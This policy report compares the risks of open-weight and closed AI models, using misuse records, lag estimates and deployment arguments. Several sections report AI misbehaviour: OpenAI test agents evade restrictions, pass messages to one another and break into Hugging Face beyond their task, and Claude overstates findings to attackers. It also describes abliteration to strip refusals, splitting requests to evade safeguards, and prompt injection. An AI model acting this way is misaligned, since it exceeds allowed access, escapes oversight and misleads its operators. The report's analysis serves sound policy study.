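If closed models reach a dangerous level of ability at time T and open models lag by L, open models reach that level at about T + L. After that, anyone who has downloaded such an open model keeps the ability, however much closed models improve. A six-month lag is reassuring when the leading closed model can't do much harm, but it means very little once that model is far past the danger level.

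Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an attacker could use GLM-5.2 to manage a team of AI agents through the stages of a computer break-in, on private machines where no AI company is watching. In his view, the model only has to be better than the victim's defences, not the best in the world.

The level that counts as dangerous therefore depends on the target. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. For a small business with no security staff, the head start may already be over. A bank that watches its network around the clock probably has longer, since The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

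Cheap open models can also save skilled attackers a lot of time. Kumari reports that in one Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an attack on Chrome. Building the attack took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40.

### Does a closed lead protect against loss of control?

The writer Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, applies the lag to a different danger, AI systems that escape human control and act against people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the best closed models have been about six months ahead for several years and will probably stay there. If closed developers have learned to make their models safe, those models will have six months to warn people about the dangerous open ones and help them prepare. Even after that, he expects defence to have the advantage.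 If closed developers haven't learned this, they lack control of the situation even without open models.

Estimates of the lag roughly support his figure of six months, though several are closer to four. But they mostly measure the wrong abilities for judging whether a system could escape control, which would require it to make long plans, hide them and keep itself running. The closest ability anyone has measured is carrying out a simulated network attack with nobody defending. K3 first succeeded at that exercise three months after Mythos Preview did, and one success might be enough for an escape.

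His argument is also in tension with his claim that the public hates preparing for threats and acts only after the first disaster. If that is true, six months' warning might pass without anyone doing much. He could answer that AI companies and their models would do the preparing, but they would still need governments to act on their findings for any defences beyond the companies' own systems.

His argument is stronger as a claim about priorities. While closed models lead, the first system capable of escaping would probably be a closed one, so closed developers have to solve the problem first whatever happens to open weights. Alexander also notes that people who download a model can use it but can't improve it into a new frontier model without a lot of computing power. With open weights, though, a solution has to work for models that strangers can retrain, and nobody knows how to do that.

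He relies on governments reacting to criminal misuse instead of preparing for it. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so he thinks a small attack would come first and frighten governments into banning open weights. He admits that there may be no small attack first, because attacks are so rare and AI is progressing so fast. A ban would also not remove copies already downloaded or bind developers in other countries. So his plan works only if the models already in circulation when the first attack happens are too weak to enable a much worse one.

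## Recorded misuse and incidents with open and closed models

Most detailed public accounts of AI misuse concern closed models, because their developers can see how customers use them. The record is therefore much fuller for Claude than for a downloaded copy of Qwen, regardless of how much each is misused.

The record also includes both deliberate misuse, where a person sets out to do something harmful or forbidden with a model, and accidents, where a developer loses control of its own system. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was an accident, so it doesn't belong in a count of what customers do with closed models.

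### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

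Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators told it they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small jobs that looked ordinary on their own. Claude's output often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

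Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

With an open-weight model, the group would not have needed a cover story or an account, and no developer could have cut it off or warned its targets. But the model would have been weaker. In AISI's tests from that period, open models were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking, and in the operations Anthropic had found in June 2025, people still directed the work closely. With an open-weight model, the campaign would probably have needed more skilled people and achieved less, though it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

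That reassurance no longer holds. On AISI's separate hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model that Anthropic released roughly five months after the campaign. A similar group could now probably run such a campaign without Anthropic's models.

### Biological research through disguised accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of research that could help develop biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists who got around Anthropic's ban on use from their regions. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers.

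Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published evidence shows only that people who hid their identities did research with both peaceful and military uses, some of it with state backing. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't easily check either interpretation.

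The safeguards varied widely in effect between cases. In one, a researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the most dangerous work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, which Anthropic believes gave mostly clerical help with planning and data.

In another case, a filter blocked a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military connections, and banned the associated accounts. The operator was back within days. The platform also used more permissive models as a fallback for requests Claude would refuse.

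In the other three cases the filters blocked little or nothing. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Two researchers working on venoms and toxins also met few obstacles, because Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

Open weights would probably have helped the bird flu researcher most, by providing a stronger model with no filter. They would have helped the platform's customers less, since those customers could already send requests elsewhere when Claude refused them. In the remaining cases, Claude gave the requested help anyway.

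If all these scientists had used downloaded models, however, Anthropic would never have learned about the work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes this point about the findings as a whole. Governments benefit from knowing about such research even when the warning comes too late to prevent a model from helping with it. But the five cases show much more success in learning about the research than in stopping it.

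### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do, and tried to keep them off the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were stuck found ways around the restrictions, left one another messages in a shared software store and started looking for solutions on other companies' systems. They got into Hugging Face using publicly exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws in its software.

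Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but many continued because they had read that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

No person directed the attack, and its cause had nothing to do with whether OpenAI publishes its weights. A developer of open models could have the same accident while testing a model before release. Keeping the weights closed mattered afterwards, because it let OpenAI quarantine the model. If outsiders had already downloaded it, they could have kept running similar agents without safeguards. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

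The incident also shows that a developer can have full records of what its models do and still not notice a problem in time. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May and saw agents reaching the internet, but the people leading the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

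Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June, which matter more for judging how well OpenAI monitored its agents.

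When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whether the agents were running on a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It had a detailed log of the attackers' actions, but a command looks the same whichever model wrote it. The answer came from OpenAI's records. If a criminal had been running a downloaded model on their own hardware, no company would have had such records, and Hugging Face might still not know.

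### Altered models and criminal services

The best-documented trend with open models is that people alter them so they stop refusing requests. A popular method, called abliteration, identifies the internal activity associated with refusing and edits the model's weights to suppress it, without the extra training that older methods use.

In May 2026 the public radio station WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. CBS News later searched for the word "abliterated" and found more than 8,000. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared within months of its release.

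These counts depend heavily on the search terms. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) used a wider set and had already found 8,608 repositories of altered models by October 2025. One altered model may also appear in several repositories, in different sizes and file formats.

The counts show that models without refusals are easy to find, but not how many people use them to cause harm. A novelist may want a model that will write a convincing murderer, and a security team may want one that will examine malicious code, which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to do after its break-in. Download figures would be only a little better, because they don't record how people use the models.

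Some altered models are used in paid services for criminals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies these services and the uncensored models behind them. It describes finding the models as the biggest barrier to such research, because Hugging Face hosts far too many to install and test individually. Customers of a criminal service usually can't see which model it runs, and the seller has good reason not to disclose it. The existence of these services is therefore much better established than their number or how much crime they enable.

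Criminals also trade in access to closed models. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen API keys and resellers who use those keys until they lose access. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

The trade in stolen access to closed models suggests that many criminals still find these models worth the trouble. They would have less reason to steal access if free, unrestricted models did everything they wanted. Quality is only part of the attraction, since a stolen key also makes someone else pay for the computing and makes the attack look like the key owner's work.

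### Sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence that open models have added to harm concerns sexual images of children. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* identifies modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making such material with AI. The image is itself the crime and the harm, whereas someone who gets dangerous advice about a virus must still succeed in a laboratory to cause harm.

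The main public figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such material online and takes reports from the public. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Of the AI-generated videos, 65% were in the worst category under UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI, according to Jacques (2026) in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*.

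The size of the increase depends on what one counts.

| What the charity counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 (worked out from the 14% rise) | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |

The figures for reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images, so the number of reports and the number of images may not rise together. If both yearly totals include videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,586. A newspaper could accurately report a small rise, a large rise, a very large rise or a fall, depending on which figure it used.

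None of these numbers measures how much material people made. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the video total partly reflects where its analysts looked and what the public reported. Material that an offender makes on his own computer and never shares won't appear in it.

The rise in videos is still too large to explain by a change in search habits alone. The charity also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. That timing fits the idea that open releases gave offenders a new capability, because those who already had image generators did not have good video generators. But the timing does not prove it, since closed video models were also improving and the total is not broken down by the tool used.

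Another still-image generator would probably add little risk, but a model that does something existing ones can't might add a lot.

There is less evidence about sexual images of adults made without their consent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the harm as well documented but find that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. This is partly because an analyst can't tell from an image of an adult whether she consented, whereas an image of a child's abuse can be classified as illegal from the image itself. The count therefore depends on victims discovering the images and coming forward. The earlier finding that open image models made such abuse easier is still persuasive, but there is no yearly total for adults, like the charity's for children, to test it against.

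### Why the totals can't be compared

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a closed model in a year, another 1,000 misuse an open-weight model on their own machines, and the two groups do equal harm. The closed model's developer catches 300 of its misusers. The police investigate both groups equally hard but can rarely tell which model somebody used, so they link only ten people to each model. About three of the ten linked to the closed model will be people the developer had already caught.

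| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the developer | 300 | 0 |
| Linked to the model by police | 10 | 10 |
| On both lists | 3 | 0 |
| Total on record | 307 | 10 |
| All users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Actual misusers per million users | 10 | 100 |

The record makes the closed model look about 30 times worse, even though the two were misused equally. But the closed model has ten times as many users in this example, so each user is ten times less likely to be misusing it. A third researcher who counted altered copies on a model hub would find thousands for the open model and none for the closed one.

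Real records have the same problems. Anthropic based one study on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A single attacker may hold many accounts, and the number would rise if Anthropic got better at detecting misuse, even if misuse stayed the same. Anthropic also describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable, not as typical misuse. They prove that such misuse happens, but they can't be used to calculate how often.

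When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody could run that search on downloaded models, so the absence of such reports about open models doesn't show that misuse of them is rare. A comparison of total reported incidents would also need to account for the popularity of the leading services. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and the products most of the public uses are closed.

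Cases of misuse can also be mislabelled. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. The customer had chosen Kimi, an open-weight model, but the activity appears in the records of Anthropic, a closed developer.

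Other operations used both open and closed models. A China-based researcher who built software for targeting air defences used Claude alongside a model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but it could not control the other model and could see only part of the project.

### Data for a fair comparison

A fairer study would begin with harms that were discovered without a developer's help. For example, researchers could take a random sample of break-ins reported to insurers and try to identify which model, if any, was used in each. They would probably often have to answer "unknown". To compare rates as well as totals, they would also need to know how much people use each kind of model.

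Developers of closed models could publish every category of ban each year, using shared definitions, and explain how they found the accounts. The companies that host open-weight models for customers could do the same. Their reports would at least separate hosted use of open models from private use, which nobody can monitor.

With two independent lists of cases, researchers can estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch already have marks. If the first list has n₁ cases, the second has n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

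N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

For the closed model in the invented example, this gives 300 × 10 / 3 = 1,000, which is correct. But the overlap is only three cases, and if chance had made it two or four, the estimate would have been 1,500 or 750. The method also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect the odds of appearing on the other, and developers break that assumption whenever they pass cases to the police. For the open-weight model there is no developer's list, so the calculation can't be done.

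To estimate marginal risk, researchers would also have to find out which other tools each offender had tried and whether they had worked.

Abuse imagery is probably the best place to start comparing recorded misuse of open and closed models. Private use of an open model leaves far more evidence on the offender's computer than anywhere else, and few people besides the police can examine it. A seized computer may still hold the model, the prompts and the images, so police could record whether each offender used a downloaded model or an online service.

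## The argument that deployment matters more than release

Some critics call the dispute over open and closed models a distraction. They think a model's effects on people depend mainly on how it is deployed, meaning which tools and permissions it has, who uses it and who checks its work. Even a perfect record of misuse would only divide cases by whether the model was open or closed, which these critics consider the wrong distinction.

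### Three claims in one charge

Release status affects how easily a developer can stop some harms. OpenAI was able to withdraw a GPT-4o update that produced flattering responses, but if people had downloaded the weights, it could not have recalled them. People who make this charge may mean that release status makes no difference to risk. The OpenAI example refutes that claim, which would require every kind of harm to be equally likely and equally easy to stop whether or not the weights are public.

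They may instead mean that release matters less than deployment. To test this, researchers could take one model and measure how much harm varies between deployments, then how much it varies between open and closed release when the deployment stays the same. The claim is true if harm varies more between deployments. Nobody seems to have run this test, and part of it can't be done because publishing the weights makes new deployments possible. For example, a stranger can't run a closed model on their own machine with its refusals removed unless they steal it. The answer probably also differs between kinds of harm.

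People who make this argument may instead mean that the dispute over release distracts governments from deployment. This could be true even if release matters a great deal. The evidence would be money, staff or legislative time that went into the dispute instead of into safer deployment. The claim is false if governments would have neglected deployment anyway.

### Why a harmless email can be part of a crime

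The best-known argument for looking at deployment comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. Both are computer scientists at Princeton who worked on the paper that defined marginal risk.

The main example in this argument is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email with a link or attachment that steals passwords or installs malicious software. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline has moved and ask her to open the new schedule. A real colleague could send the same words. The harm comes from the attachment and the sender's purpose, and the criminal doesn't have to reveal either to the model that writes the email.

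Suppose a model receives a million requests for work emails, 1,000 of them from criminals who want phishing emails, and it can't tell those requests from the honest ones. If it refuses a tenth of all requests, it blocks about 100 phishing emails and 99,900 honest ones. To block all the phishing emails, it would have to refuse every request.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in other areas. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading information on social media did 50 times more to increase vaccine hesitancy than false information.

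They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, wherever attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

Later evidence supports their account of why refusals fail. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests only when the wording was malicious. The group that used Claude for espionage got help by making each request look ordinary.

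But the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay claims more than their argument supports, and they allow some exceptions themselves. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the context, so they want models to refuse to make them. They originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. A developer can still have the model refuse to produce any nudes, which limits its usefulness much less than refusing to write any emails would. They add that developers can try to enforce this "at least for closed models". So for this harm, how a model is released strongly affects whether the safeguard lasts.

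Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that developers of closed models can monitor requests. One email about a deadline looks innocent, but 3,000 of them addressed to the staff of one hospital look suspicious. A reviewer who looks back over an account has much more evidence than a model judging a single request. This gives closed models an advantage, though in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor knew of little reliable evidence about how well such monitoring worked.

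Their argument is also mainly about refusals, where a model has the knowledge to help and must either provide it or refuse. It applies less to leaving knowledge out of training, since a model that was never trained on virology is less useful to an attacker even if it can't tell who is an attacker. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either in general. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* criticises governments for focusing too much on models, but still cites the filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that such measures may work well against certain harms.

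### Who can actually use a model

Publishing a model doesn't help people who can't run it. Mike Linksvayer, then head of developer policy at the code-sharing site GitHub, argued at a Georgetown University event in June 2025 that closed AI is in some ways the bigger risk because it reaches so many people. Broadband Breakfast's *Risks of Open Source AI Also Exist in Closed Systems* (2025) quotes him as saying that a cheap closed system "with a nice user interface" is the biggest risk. He added that state-sponsored attackers have their own capabilities, so open models add nothing to what they can do.

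He is probably right about common misuse that takes little skill, such as writing abusive messages. If a service has hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny share of them can do a lot of harm. But he leaves out criminals who can run a downloaded model but can't train one, and they may gain the most from open weights. He also treats ease of use as a feature of closed systems, but anyone can put a simple interface on an open model. Solaiman and colleagues describe apps built on image generators that have let people, including minors, make sexual deepfakes without any technical knowledge.

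Solaiman and colleagues think debates about release are too narrow because they cover whether a component is available but not who can use it. They divide access into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run or adapt a model. Technical usability covers the interfaces, tools and skills people need to work with it. Utility is what users can get from it, including the languages it handles, whether it accepts images, and how much text it can take in at once.

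They applied this to four leading language models of early 2025, two open-weight and two closed.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Chips needed to run it yourself | 12 Nvidia H100s, about $300,000 | 8 Nvidia H200s, about $256,000 | Not possible | Not possible |
| API price per million tokens sent | $5 | $0.07–0.27 | $10 | $3 |
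| API price per million tokens received | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Ready-made chat interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages listed | 8 | About 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Text it can take in at once | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |

For someone without a few hundred thousand dollars of hardware, the open and closed models were surprisingly similar. Claude was slightly cheaper than Llama through an API, and the price difference between Llama and DeepSeek was larger. The language counts are less reliable because they come from the developers' documentation. GPT-4's list, for example, omits Portuguese, which the model can write.

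The comparison also doesn't show whether a developer can withdraw access, which matters for safety. All four models get a "yes" for fine-tuning, but OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw the option, while Meta and DeepSeek can't. Solaiman and colleagues discuss the loss of control, but their framework shows who can use a model more clearly than it shows who can stop that use.

Hardware costs are a weak barrier against attackers. An attacker can rent chips, misuse cloud companies' free credits, or settle for a smaller model. Solaiman and colleagues already described models that ran on phones.

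### One set of weights in three places

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that needs eight data-centre chips to run. A hosting company offers the model to customers and monitors how they use it. A hospital runs a copy to summarise patients' records. A criminal runs another copy to write phishing emails to the hospital's staff.

| | Monitored host | Hospital | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
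| Resources | The host pays for the chips and charges by the token | The hospital buys or rents chips and pays staff to run them | The attacker rents chips or uses a smaller model |
| Technical usability | Anyone can use the chat window | Technicians connect the model to the records, and doctors use a simple screen | He needs some skill, or an altered copy and free tools |
| Utility | General tasks | Fine-tuned on the hospital's own notes | Fine-tuned for fraud, with refusals removed |
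| Who can stop a request | The host | The hospital | Only the attacker |

The host can use the usual filters, limits and account bans. But it also sees whatever its honest customers send, which is one reason the hospital keeps its records on its own machines.

When a hospital uses a model to summarize patient records, the main danger is a mistake, such as a summary that leaves out an allergy. The hospital can test the model on old records, limit which files it can open and have a doctor check each summary. The developer can't do any of this because it doesn't know the hospital's patients or routines.

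The attacker can add the same controls but has no reason to. Krikorian gives a similar example, in which one developer turns an open model into a scam-call operation and another turns the same model into a nurse-advice line. He argues that the actual decisions happen in the harness around the model. But the scammer also writes his own harness, so any safeguards in it would be up to him.

Suppose instead that the developer had kept the weights closed and hosted the model itself. Customers of the monitored service would notice little difference. The hospital could still use the model if it was willing to send its records to the developer, and it would still need a doctor to check the summaries. The attacker would need an account, a different model or stolen weights. Closing the weights therefore changes the attacker's options far more than it changes the safety of the hospital's summaries.

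### When the deployer wants the system to be safe

The deployment argument is strongest for errors. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake in 2% of the hospital's summaries, or 200 out of 10,000. If doctors catch three-quarters of these, 50 reach patients. With a model that makes half as many mistakes but no checks, 100 would reach patients. In this invented case, checking the summaries does more good than halving the error rate, and neither depends on whether the weights are public.

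The model still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that studying models makes sense when the worry is people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice. A hospital needs to know how often a model makes mistakes before it can decide how much checking to pay for.

Bias also depends heavily on who uses the system. Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages, and Vietnamese was not one of them. A hospital with many Vietnamese-speaking patients might find that the model summarised their notes less accurately than everyone else's. Testing the model on the hospital's own patients would reveal this gap, which an average test score would hide. The hospital could then fine-tune the model, choose another one or have people write those summaries. Open weights may make the problem easier to fix, but the hospital would still have to test for it first.

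Some failures appear only when people use a product in ways its developer didn't expect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's governance paper discusses reports of people whose mental or physical health suffered after they used chatbots. Safety training can become less effective during very long conversations, so a model that passes tests of short exchanges may still fail someone who talks to it for hours every night. The paper draws a comparison with car manufacturers, who must plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when the contract forbids it. A chatbot's developer can likewise test long conversations, limit their length or direct people to human help. These product choices matter at least as much for closed services, which most of the public uses, as for open models.

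### When the attacker is the deployer

Advice about good oversight does not restrain attackers who run the weights themselves, because no one else can impose safeguards on them. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which argues for publishing the most capable models by default, concedes that an open model will be easier to misuse than a closed equivalent, all else equal.

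It answers that other people can still interrupt the crime. Banks can block payments, social media companies can remove posts, security firms can repair software, and suppliers can control dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about phishing. It's a good argument when the attacker needs something that someone else controls. A scammer needs his email to arrive and his victim's bank to send the money. Someone building a biological weapon may have to order DNA, and the supplier can screen the order.

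The reply is weaker for hacking, because the victim may be the only one able to stop the attack. It fails for sexual images of children, because a platform that removes an image can limit its spread but can't prevent it from being made.

Relying on outside defences also moves the cost of protection from developers to potential victims. If a model makes phishing cheaper, a small clinic has to buy better email protection, although it had no say in the release and earned nothing from it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of it, but say there is no legal way to make them.

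Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question after the release of much more capable models, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still favor resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks) over restrictions on release. Restrictions rely on a single point of control, they argue, so people who have made no other preparations are unprotected if it fails. They point out that software companies made the internet safer by paying people to report flaws and by improving their updates, without restricting access to computers.

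But they also accept two reasons to think release matters. Companies usually adopt AI slowly because they have to build products and reorganise their work, but an attacker can skip both. In the invented example, the attacker could be sending emails while the hospital was still negotiating a contract. They also say that restricting access to advanced systems may help in the short run, while schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They doubt it can help for longer, because open models are only months behind closed ones.

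Imperfect safeguards can still be worth having. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on a table. A determined thief can break into the cabinet, but many people won't try. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees another advantage in having a company that victims can hold liable, as Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI after the July 2026 intrusion.

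### What tools change

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment system. When a model only writes text, somebody usually has to act on its mistakes before they do harm. An agent can act on its own mistakes, so permissions and oversight matter more.

Suppose the company that uses a model to summarise customer complaints now lets it issue refunds. A dishonest customer could hide an instruction in a complaint telling the model to refund $5,000. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's text together and may confuse them. In *AI Security Policy*, ekr (2026) warns that anyone who can give a model input can deliberately make it misbehave, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate this risk. The company can limit the damage by letting the model issue refunds of up to $50 and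 sending larger ones to a person. This limit works equally well with a closed model like Claude and an open one like Kimi.

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 is a more serious example of poor isolation and oversight, and it happened with closed models.

Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports two opposing views of the risks of open models. Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, says models have vulnerabilities whether they are open or closed, and that a business must secure the whole system it deploys. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Gilbert's advice is sound for businesses that want a secure system, but Princen's claim is more convincing when the people deploying a model don't want it to be secure.

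Tools reduce the skilled work an attacker has to do. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wanted testers to warn society if AI could automate a whole attack, from studying a victim's social media and writing the phishing email to taking over the account, stealing information and hiding the evidence. Kimi K3's attack on a simulated network and the espionage campaign run through Claude don't match their example exactly, but they come close enough to count as the warning they asked for.

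Agents also weaken the original phishing argument. A model that writes one email has no information about where the link leads, but an agent that also builds the fake login page and uses the stolen password has evidence of the whole crime. A hosted agent could refuse at that point, or the host could notice the pattern and close the account. The attacker can hide his purpose by dividing the work among several accounts, but that takes time and leaves more accounts for the host to find. If he runs the weights privately, he can remove the refusals and have one agent do everything. Safeguards therefore become more useful as agents have more information about a crime, and attackers gain more from weights that let them remove those safeguards.

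### Does the dispute take attention from deployment?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's governance paper has the most evidence on what officials focus on. It compares laws, guidance and research plans from the United States, the European Union and Britain, and finds that many concentrate on testing and changing models. America's standards agency published a broad framework in 2023 that covered the people and organisations using AI, but its later work focused more on technical questions. When the British and American AI institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, they relied mainly on standard tests of what the models could do.

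These examples show that models get too much attention, but not that the argument about open weights is the cause, since o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both closed. The paper also describes rules based on how people use AI. American federal agencies must assess particular uses that affect rights or safety, a requirement the Biden administration introduced and the Trump administration kept. Governments can evidently consider deployment while the dispute over release continues.

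*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that safety researchers study harmful capabilities heavily but know very little about how attackers use AI. That is a good reason to fund research on such use, though again it applies to open and closed models alike.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models away from bad actors may divert political and financial resources from upgrading cyber infrastructure. This is plausible, since officials have limited time and money. Showing that it has happened would require an example of a security programme that lost funding or staff to efforts to restrict models.

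Concern about open models may also have led security agencies to pay more attention to defence. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the Five Eyes agencies issued their June warning because they no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer another explanation for why governments neglect resilience. Building resilience requires legislators to provide money, several agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their security, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government is bad at this kind of work. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the executive branch can do much of it alone. If the government's difficulty with such work is the main obstacle, hospitals could remain just as poorly defended even if everyone stopped arguing about open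 weights.

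## The argument that infrastructure matters more than openness

Some critics of the dispute over releasing models worry more about corporate power than about safety. They argue that if a handful of companies own the chips, data centres and websites that every model depends on, publishing weights leaves those companies about as powerful as before.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in November 2024. Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, made it again in a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute. The argument has four steps.

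1. Advanced AI needs large amounts of data, labour and computing power, and a way to reach users.
2. A few companies control most of these.
3. Publishing a model's weights shares none of them.
4. So publishing weights does not by itself spread power.

Whittaker accepts that open models are useful. A factory can run one without sending confidential data to a cloud company, and outsiders can adapt it to their own needs. But she objects to the claim that open models break up the industry's concentration. She thinks people borrowed that claim from open-source software without checking that it applies to AI.

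Even if all the premises are true, they show only that openness is not enough. Openness could still affect power, and infrastructure may not always matter more.

### What the weights leave out

Most open-weight developers do not release their training data. Nvidia, which offers Kimi K3 to its customers, lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed. Secrecy has also become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

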